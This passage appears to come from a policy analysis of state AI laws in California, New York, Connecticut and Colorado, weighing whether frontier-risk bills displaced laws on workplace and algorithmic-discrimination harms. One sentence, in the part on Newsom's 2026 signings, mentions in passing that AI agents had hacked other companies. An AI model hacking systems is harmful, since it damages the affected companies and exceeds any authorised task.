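SB 947, McNerney's second attempt at a workplace law, passed the Senate by 29 votes to 9. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the result with other evidence or with the data behind it, and the employer has to tell the worker. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found no other US state with such a ban.

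McNerney's narrower bill dropped much of what Newsom had disliked in SB 7. The vetoed bill had also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and had usually required notice before an employer used the software (National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026)). The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to the new bill, but Newsom signed it on 30 September, the last day he could act (Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026)). It takes effect in July 2027 and applies to firing but not hiring, so it won't help applicants whom software rejects.

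AB 1018 would have helped her. It left the inactive file on 21 August 2026, more than eleven months after Wiener's motion and ten days before the session ended. Bauer-Kahan had cut it back severely by then. The Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) says the new version dropped detailed impact assessments and outside audits, and applied several duties only when a decision went against someone. The council called the changes meaningful improvements but still opposed the bill.

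Senators amended AB 1018 again on 28 August, two years to the day after they last amended AB 2930. The 72-hour rule again left only the final day of the session for a vote. The bill was ready for a vote on 30 August, but FastDemocracy listed no further action as of 9 November. The two-year session is over, so Bauer-Kahan's proposal would have to start again as a new bill.

It is unclear why the Senate never voted. Time was short on 31 August, but supporters had left the bill inactive from January until late August, although the Senate could have considered it during those months. Continuing disagreement over the text or too few votes would explain both the long wait and the late amendments.

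If other business did crowd out AB 1018, frontier risk would be only one possible cause. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026) describes a final week of disputes over wildfire liability, sexual-assault lawsuits and children's safety online. The Assembly's speaker said lawmakers had spent hundreds of hours on the wildfire proposal, which then collapsed. However, most of the wildfire dispute took place in the Assembly, while AB 1018 was waiting in the Senate.

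AB 1405 is a more direct rival to AB 1018. Both bills were Bauer-Kahan's and needed the Senate's approval. She may have put more effort into the one with better prospects, as with her chatbot bill in 2025. But business groups had much more reason to fight AB 1018, which would have exposed employers to lawsuits, than AB 1405's register, which imposes no duties on most of them.

### Who worked on both

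The same few legislators wrote bills for both agendas. McNerney is the clearest case, with SB 7 and SB 947 on workers and SB 813 on AI safety. He introduced SB 813 in February 2025, but it didn't pass the Senate until the following January, after SB 7 had passed both chambers and been vetoed. If McNerney's office was short of time in 2025, the workplace bill may have delayed the safety bill. Frontier-risk campaigners complain about this kind of displacement, but the delay was brief and McNerney isn't known to have given this reason for it. In 2026 he got both a safety bill and a workplace bill signed.

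McNerney and Bauer-Kahan also cooperated. Webster (2026), in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, reported in June that lawmakers were working together on two bills about independent assessment, evidently SB 813 and AB 1405. McNerney, who had written workplace protections, and Bauer-Kahan, the legislature's main campaigner against algorithmic discrimination, were both spending time on AI audits. This may have left them less time for their other bills, though sharing the negotiations reduces the time each lawmaker needs.

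The Assembly privacy committee considered both AB 2930 in 2024 and SB 813 in 2026, and Bauer-Kahan chaired it both times. She could have held SB 813 back to protect her own bill, but the committee let it through.

The organisations behind the bills overlapped less. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047. The Service Employees International Union's California branch and TechEquity Action sponsored AB 1018, and the state's union federation sponsored SB 947. A union lobbyist working on SB 947 was unlikely to lose hours to a frontier-model bill, and more likely to lose them to the federation's surveillance and layoff bills.

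Digital-rights groups have more subjects to cover. The Electronic Frontier Foundation followed nearly 100 California bills over two years, on subjects from police surveillance to 3D printers, according to *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026), which counts SB 947 as a win. With that many bills to follow, the group could spend only a little of its time on a single frontier-model bill.

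The bills' opponents overlapped more than their supporters did. Technology companies and business groups fought SB 1047, AB 1018 and the workplace bills. They had the resources to fight all of them at once, so a campaign against one bill did little to reduce opposition to the others.

The two agendas could compete over enforcement, though they didn't in the legislature. The attorney general enforces SB 53 and can also enforce SB 947. If his office had only enough lawyers for one large AI case, it could choose to pursue a developer that hid a safety incident over an employer that let software fire people. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the state labor commissioner and local prosecutors can also enforce SB 947, which reduces that risk.

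### Signing one bill to make up for refusing another

A governor who wanted a reputation for regulating AI without angering technology companies too often might sign one AI bill partly to soften criticism for vetoing another. The two bills would then compete even if the legislature had plenty of time for both, because the governor would sign only a limited number.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the best evidence. His message says that in the previous 30 days he had signed "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks posed by AI". He cited them as an example of expert work leading to good legislation, in contrast to SB 1047, which he thought lacked evidence. A reader could instead take the list as a claim that he had already done enough because present-harm laws made up for the missing frontier law. Whatever his reason for including it, the list helped him defend the veto.

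In the veto message, Newsom also faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. AB 2930 addressed those concerns, but it had died four weeks earlier, so the legislature had sent him no bill on automated decisions that he could have signed to offset the frontier veto.

In 2025 the order was reversed. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later. On the day of that veto, he also signed a bill on companion chatbots, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) points out that he vetoed a second chatbot bill with more substantial limits. Both chatbot bills addressed present harms, so although signing one and vetoing the other looks like a trade, it was not a trade between the two agendas. Elletson's account of the SB 7 veto gives Newsom's objections to the bill and does not mention him citing his signing of SB 53 as an offset.

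Governor Newsom's decisions fit a simpler pattern. He vetoed a demanding frontier-model bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. He vetoed a broad workplace bill, SB 7, in 2025 and signed a narrower one, SB 947, in 2026. Each time, the bill's author had come back with a text closer to what the veto message asked for. This pattern explains why SB 7 failed and SB 947 succeeded without any reference to SB 53.

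The 2026 signings are also evidence against the idea that Newsom would sign only a fixed number of AI bills each year. He signed the two audit bills on 9 September and three major child-safety bills the next day. SB 947 followed on 30 September as part of a package of 13 AI-related bills, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). But he may have been more willing to sign everything than in 2025, because he was near the end of his final term, AI agents had hacked other companies over the summer, and he was criticising President Trump for a lack of federal leadership. If a 2025 staff memo recommended vetoing SB 7 because he had signed SB 53, that would settle the question.

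The possibility of a veto may also have affected a bill before it reached the governor. AB 1018's supporters withdrew it in 2025 to negotiate with his office, so his known preferences influenced the bill without a veto. If he had told them privately that one major AI law was enough for the year, SB 53 would have displaced AB 1018, but Bauer-Kahan and Gordon didn't include that among their public reasons.

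### New York's RAISE Act and S 1169

New York passed its frontier-model bill first. The legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The late changes were substantial. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) says the December text required developers to write a safety protocol, put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and submit to independent audits. The amended version centres on a published framework that explains how a developer manages risk. Engine says this version closely follows California's SB 53. As in California, supporters of frontier-risk regulation accepted a milder law to get one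 passed.

S 1169 went further on present harms than any of the California bills that became law. It would have required independent audits of high-risk systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination and let both individuals and the attorney general sue. The Senate passed it and sent it to the Assembly in June 2026. Steptoe's tracker lists S 1169 and its Assembly counterpart, A 8884, as failed by 3 August.

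It is unclear why the Assembly didn't pass the bill. Its late arrival may have contributed, since New York's regular session usually ends in June. But the Assembly had its own version and didn't need to wait for the Senate's. It also found time to pass other AI bills, including one on warnings for generative AI in January, one on training data in May and one on labelling synthetic content on 4 June.

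The right to sue is a plausible obstacle, because it lets people bring claims against companies without a public official's approval. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's replacement law. Industry opposition is well documented in California, but it remains a guess in New York without a statement from Assembly leaders or a record of negotiations over A 8884.

The RAISE amendments are unlikely to have been the cause, because Hochul had signed them more than two months before S 1169 reached the Assembly. Talks over the amendments could have taken up some of the same negotiators' time during the winter, which would matter if A 8884 had been ready for a vote then.

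Many other New York bills failed along with S 1169. Steptoe lists 18 measures under civil liberties and consumer protection, all of which failed, including bills on automated lending, tenant-screening software, and restaurants that change their prices by algorithm. More radical frontier proposals failed too, among them a licensing scheme for advanced AI and a bill to make developers strictly liable for certain injuries. This suggests that work on RAISE did not displace the discrimination bills, since that should also have left the other frontier bills better off.

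## Connecticut and Colorado: one combined bill and one rewritten law

In May 2026 Connecticut enacted a single law covering frontier developers, chatbots and hiring software, which makes it a test of whether one bill can address both agendas. Colorado replaced its broad law on automated decisions the same month, although the state had no frontier-model law that could have crowded it out. The Colorado case is therefore a test of whether a law on present harms can be weakened even when no frontier-risk law competes with it.

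### Two Connecticut bills without a House vote

Connecticut state senator James Maroney, a Democrat who co-chairs the General Law Committee, wrote broad bills against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and 2025. The bills covered fields such as employment, health care and housing, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*. The Senate passed both, but the House took up neither because Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto.

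A shortage of floor time probably didn't stop the 2025 bill, because House leaders had little reason to spend time on a bill that Lamont would refuse to sign. Lamont, a former business executive, feared the bills would hurt Connecticut's competitiveness and add to a patchwork of state laws. Cost may have been a lesser obstacle. Legislative staff estimated that one of Maroney's earlier bills could cost $3 million or more in its first budget year, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill*.

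Maroney saved part of his proposal by putting some of the housing protections into a 2025 update of the state's privacy law.

### How SB 5 passed

In 2026 Maroney limited the discrimination part of his new bill, SB 5, to employment, and added rules for companion chatbots and protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. On 21 April, the day of the Senate vote, he replaced the bill's whole text with a version that included several other bills. The session was nearly over, and many AI bills were still waiting in the Senate. "We're trying to combine where we can," he told CT Mirror.

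Legislative time was apparently scarce, but Maroney merged bills, so he did not have to choose between the two agendas. The new text also included parts of two bills that Governor Lamont supported. One part provided for a sandbox for testing AI products under lighter rules, and the other restricted young people's use of social media and chatbots. CT Mirror thought these additions were meant to win him over.

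The Senate passed SB 5 by 32 votes to 4, and the House passed it on 1 May by 131 to 17. Lamont signed it on 27 May, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026). Some accounts say 29 May, which is when his office announced it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026).

Merging the bills left senators less time to read them. Rob Sampson, a Republican, complained that he had received three or four complete rewrites in about 24 hours. Maroney then spent the first hour of debate explaining most of the bill in answer to questions from Paul Cicarella, the committee's senior Republican senator. Cicarella spoke in favour of the bill.

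The table draws on the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) and the fiscal note discussed below.

| Part of SB 5 | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | No retaliation against whistleblowers, and an anonymous reporting channel at the largest companies | Attorney general |
| Companion chatbots | Detection of suicidal or violent statements, referral to help, and limits on use by minors | Attorney general |
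| Hiring and other job decisions | Written notice that software is involved | Attorney general |
| Discrimination by employers that use software | Nothing new, but using software is no defence | Human-rights commission and courts |
| Social media for minors | Age checks, limits on personalised feeds, and health warnings | Consumer protection department |
| State agencies' own AI | Impact assessments before buying certain systems | Administrative services department sets standards |

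SB 5's frontier section is much weaker than California's SB 53. It protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, meaning that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let certain employees report such risks anonymously, and must update directors on the reports every quarter. The section doesn't require developers to publish a safety plan or tell the state about incidents. The maximum civil penalty is $1,000 per violation, though the attorney general can ask a court to order a developer to comply.

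Lawmakers left stricter rules for later. SB 5 creates a working group that must propose legislation on general-purpose models and report by 1 February 2027.

### What SB 5 dropped

The hiring rules weakened between the committee's approval in March and the Senate vote in April. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) says the committee's version let people examine and correct inaccurate third-party data used in an employment decision. The Office of Legislative Research doesn't describe this right in the version the Senate passed. Maroney told Pluribus News that, at the request of Lamont's office, he had also removed a duty to explain decisions that went against a worker or applicant.

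The committee's version would also have made it a "discriminatory practice" for an employer to use hiring software without disclosing it. This would have given the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which handles discrimination complaints, jurisdiction over failures to disclose. Under the final law, only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure requirement.

One change helped workers. The committee's version treated anti-bias testing as a defence against a discrimination claim, but the final law only lets the commission or a court consider the tests as evidence, along with their quality, their results and the employer's response.

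An applicant rejected by hiring software therefore gets less from SB 5 than she would have gotten from the committee's version. From October 2027, the employer has to tell her the software's name, its purpose and the kinds of personal data it uses before the decision, but it doesn't have to tell her why it rejected her. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the employment rules require no risk assessments and don't address "algorithmic discrimination", the central subject of Maroney's first two bills.

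Maroney also removed parts unrelated to discrimination, including a technology advisory board, a workforce research centre, limits on using AI to alter state employees' union contracts, and a "safe harbor" programme offering companies temporary regulatory flexibility. He replaced a duty to make AI-generated content detectable with a narrower duty to embed information about its origin in images, audio and video.

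These cuts lowered the bill's first-year cost from about $4.3 million in the committee's version to between $1.7 million and $2 million in the final one, based on adding up the figures in the legislature's two fiscal notes. Dropping a $2 million health programme accounts for most of the saving. Several departments had told the committee that the governor's budget contained no money for their new duties, so state budget pressure may explain some of the other cuts. But removing the duty to explain a rejection saved the state no identifiable sum.

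### Seven posts for both agendas

The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis's final *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) estimates that the attorney general needs seven new employees to enforce the law: three lawyers, two information-technology analysts, a programme manager and a paralegal. Their pay and benefits would cost about $890,000 in the first full year. They would handle the rules on frontier developers, chatbots, hiring software, AI subscriptions and embedded information about content.

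The committee's version would have divided this work between two agencies. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' earlier *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated that the consumer protection department would hire four people to enforce the frontier and subscription rules and run the safe harbor programme, and that the attorney general would hire seven to enforce the chatbot and hiring rules. The final bill gave the attorney general the frontier and subscription rules too, but the estimate for that office stayed at seven people and the same cost.

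Combining the agendas in one law thus made both depend on the same small staff. If two of the three lawyers spent six months on a whistleblower's case against a frontier developer, only one would be left to work on chatbots and hiring software.

That conflict may be rare, because few companies train frontier models and the state has to learn of retaliation before it can sue. Chatbot cases are more likely than whistleblower cases to take lawyers away from hiring cases. The staggered start dates also help, since the whistleblower rules apply from October 2026 and the hiring notices a year later. For violations of the hiring rules in the last three months of 2027, the attorney general can give employers 60 days to fix the problem before suing.

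The fiscal note estimates what the law needs but doesn't grant any money. If legislators fund only three or four of the seven posts, the two agendas will be much more likely to compete. The attorney general's budget and the team's case list for 2028 would show whether hiring software received any attention.

### Did the frontier section help or hurt?

The frontier section probably didn't replace stronger discrimination duties. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), from early April, shows that the committee's version already limited the frontier section to whistleblowers and internal reporting. The hiring rules shrank in the final version, while the frontier rules stayed much the same. The broad discrimination duties had already failed twice because of Lamont's veto threats.

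Lobbying also focused mainly on the hiring rules. Colleges, restaurants, staffing agencies and telecoms companies objected to them in testimony. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association called the rules unnecessary because state law already protects employees. After the bill passed, the association said it had worked to "narrow, clarify, or limit" provisions that could disrupt business (CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026)). The state's union federation asked for impact assessments and a right for workers to sue, but got neither.

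The frontier section attracted less dispute. An alliance of colleges asked the committee to make sure the section didn't cover academic researchers or small start-ups. Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, supported the whistleblower protections but thought the threshold for a catastrophic risk was much too high. Senators who opposed the whole bill mostly said it was too broad, would harm businesses or dealt with a matter for Congress.

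There is little sign that the frontier section won votes either. When the Senate passed the bill, Maroney began with the need to protect children and seniors from chatbots (Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026)). In his signing statement, Lamont described a balance that included protecting children and treating workers fairly, according to MLex's *Connecticut Gov. Lamont signs AI legislation with chatbot, employment provisions* (2026). Some legislators valued the frontier section, and Representative Nick Menapace called whistleblower protection essential to public safety. But the chatbot and youth rules probably helped the frontier section pass more than it helped them.

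### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, took the approach Maroney had wanted. It required developers of high-risk AI systems, and businesses that used them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Those businesses would also have needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments. Legislators had already narrowed the bill considerably under pressure from technology companies, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a review of Colorado's AI bills.

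Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but wrote to legislators that he worried about its effect on a developing industry and preferred a national law. He also objected that the act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, which is essentially an objection to disparate impact. He urged legislators to revise the act before it took effect in February 2026.

Colorado legislators tried to amend the state's AI law in the spring of 2025, but their bill, SB 25-318, failed. Governor Polis called them back in August for a special session, mainly to close a budget gap caused by federal tax changes, but also to consider AI.

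The session's AI bill, SB 25B-004, postponed the 2024 act from 1 February to 30 June 2026. It began as a transparency measure, but legislators reduced it to a change of date when negotiations over a replacement for the 2024 act broke down. CAID describes the bill inconsistently, in one place as this postponement and in another as a transparency law requiring disclosures and impact assessments. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, also describes the 2024 act as due to take effect on 30 June.

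That October Polis set up a work group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists. On 17 March 2026 it unanimously proposed repealing and replacing the act. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and main author of the 2024 act, was one of the new bill's sponsors, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The bill, SB 26-189, passed with broad support from both parties. Polis signed it on 14 May, the day after the session ended, so the 2024 act never took effect.

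### A loan refusal under the old and new laws

Suppose an online lender uses software to score applicants and refuses a woman in Denver a loan. The table compares what she could have expected from each law. The details in the last column come from the work group's March draft.

| | 2024 act, never in force | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lender uses the software | Manage and assess the risk of discrimination | No duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination |
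| Before the decision | Tell her that AI is involved | Tell her that AI is involved |
| After the refusal | Give the main reasons | Give information about the decision and the data, within 30 days |
| If the data are wrong | Let her correct them | Let her correct them |
| If she disputes the result | Allow an appeal, with human review where feasible | Let her ask for human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, after 90 days to fix the problem |

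Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the final law keeps notices, documentation and consumer rights. The law applies only if the software "materially influences" the decision, and CAID considers this test stricter than the old law's "substantial factor" test. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the final law includes accommodations for creditors, so the lender may have lighter duties than the table suggests.

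The two laws would help her about equally if the lender had recorded her income wrongly, because under either one she could correct the figure and ask a person to look again.

The two laws differ more if the software marks down everyone from her neighbourhood, where most residents are Black. Her data are accurate, so she has nothing to correct, and an employee reviewing only her file may see nothing unusual. The 2024 act would have required the lender to look for this pattern before anyone complained. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). She could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but she would have trouble getting the evidence, and the CFPB is now unlikely to bring such a case for her.

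The new law does add one protection against discrimination. As Holland & Knight reads it, the law voids contract terms that shift a business's liability for its own discriminatory use of such software to another company. For example, a software company can't use a contract to make its customers pay for discrimination that the software company caused.

### Why Colorado retreated

Compliance cost is the best-documented reason. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, critics said the 2024 act would impose large costs on companies with employees or customers in Colorado, and many technology businesses warned that companies would avoid the state. Polis had expressed similar worries from the start. CAID attributes the failure of the spring 2025 bill to a broad coalition of technology companies.

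A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI added pressure. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 act (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The order may have hurried legislators, but the work group had published its replacement almost six weeks earlier. Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the 2024 act that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

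xAI builds frontier models, so a frontier developer did help to undo a present-harm law. But it was fighting regulation as a business and was not asking the state to work on catastrophic risk instead.

State budget pressure is a weaker explanation. The work group proposed its replacement for the 2024 act months after the special session, and most of the costs that critics of the act complained about would have fallen on companies rather than the state. Still, the budget gap was the main reason for the special session, and work on it may have left less time to negotiate over AI. CAID also reports that three bills to use AI against wildfires failed because they cost money.

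### Was there a frontier bill in Colorado?

Only one Colorado bill, HB 25-1212, might have competed with the 2024 act, and it stalled in 2025. CAID describes it as a bill on police use of AI, but it appears that it would have protected whistleblowers at companies that develop large models, much like Connecticut's frontier section. It probably did not displace the 2024 act, because it failed a year before the replacement passed.

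CAID sorts Colorado's main AI bills into five subjects, none of which is frontier risk: deepfakes, consumer protection, algorithmic pricing, government use and health care. Polis also vetoed a 2025 bill to stop landlords using software to coordinate rents, because he thought it was too broad. Present-harm bills in Colorado therefore faced a sceptical governor and business opposition, but did not compete with a frontier-model law.

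Connecticut's applicants might have got more than a notice if SB 5 had left out frontier developers, but the comparison with Colorado makes that less likely. Both states moved from preventing discrimination towards telling people about software, and both governors had worried about how stricter rules would affect business. Colorado's new law still covers more than Connecticut's, including loans and housing. However, Colorado's legislators were replacing an existing act, while Maroney had no such law to bargain with.

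In Colorado, a lack of legislative time could have helped preserve the 2024 act, which was due to take effect on 30 June unless legislators changed it again. If a frontier bill had filled their calendar that spring, they might not have had time to weaken the act.
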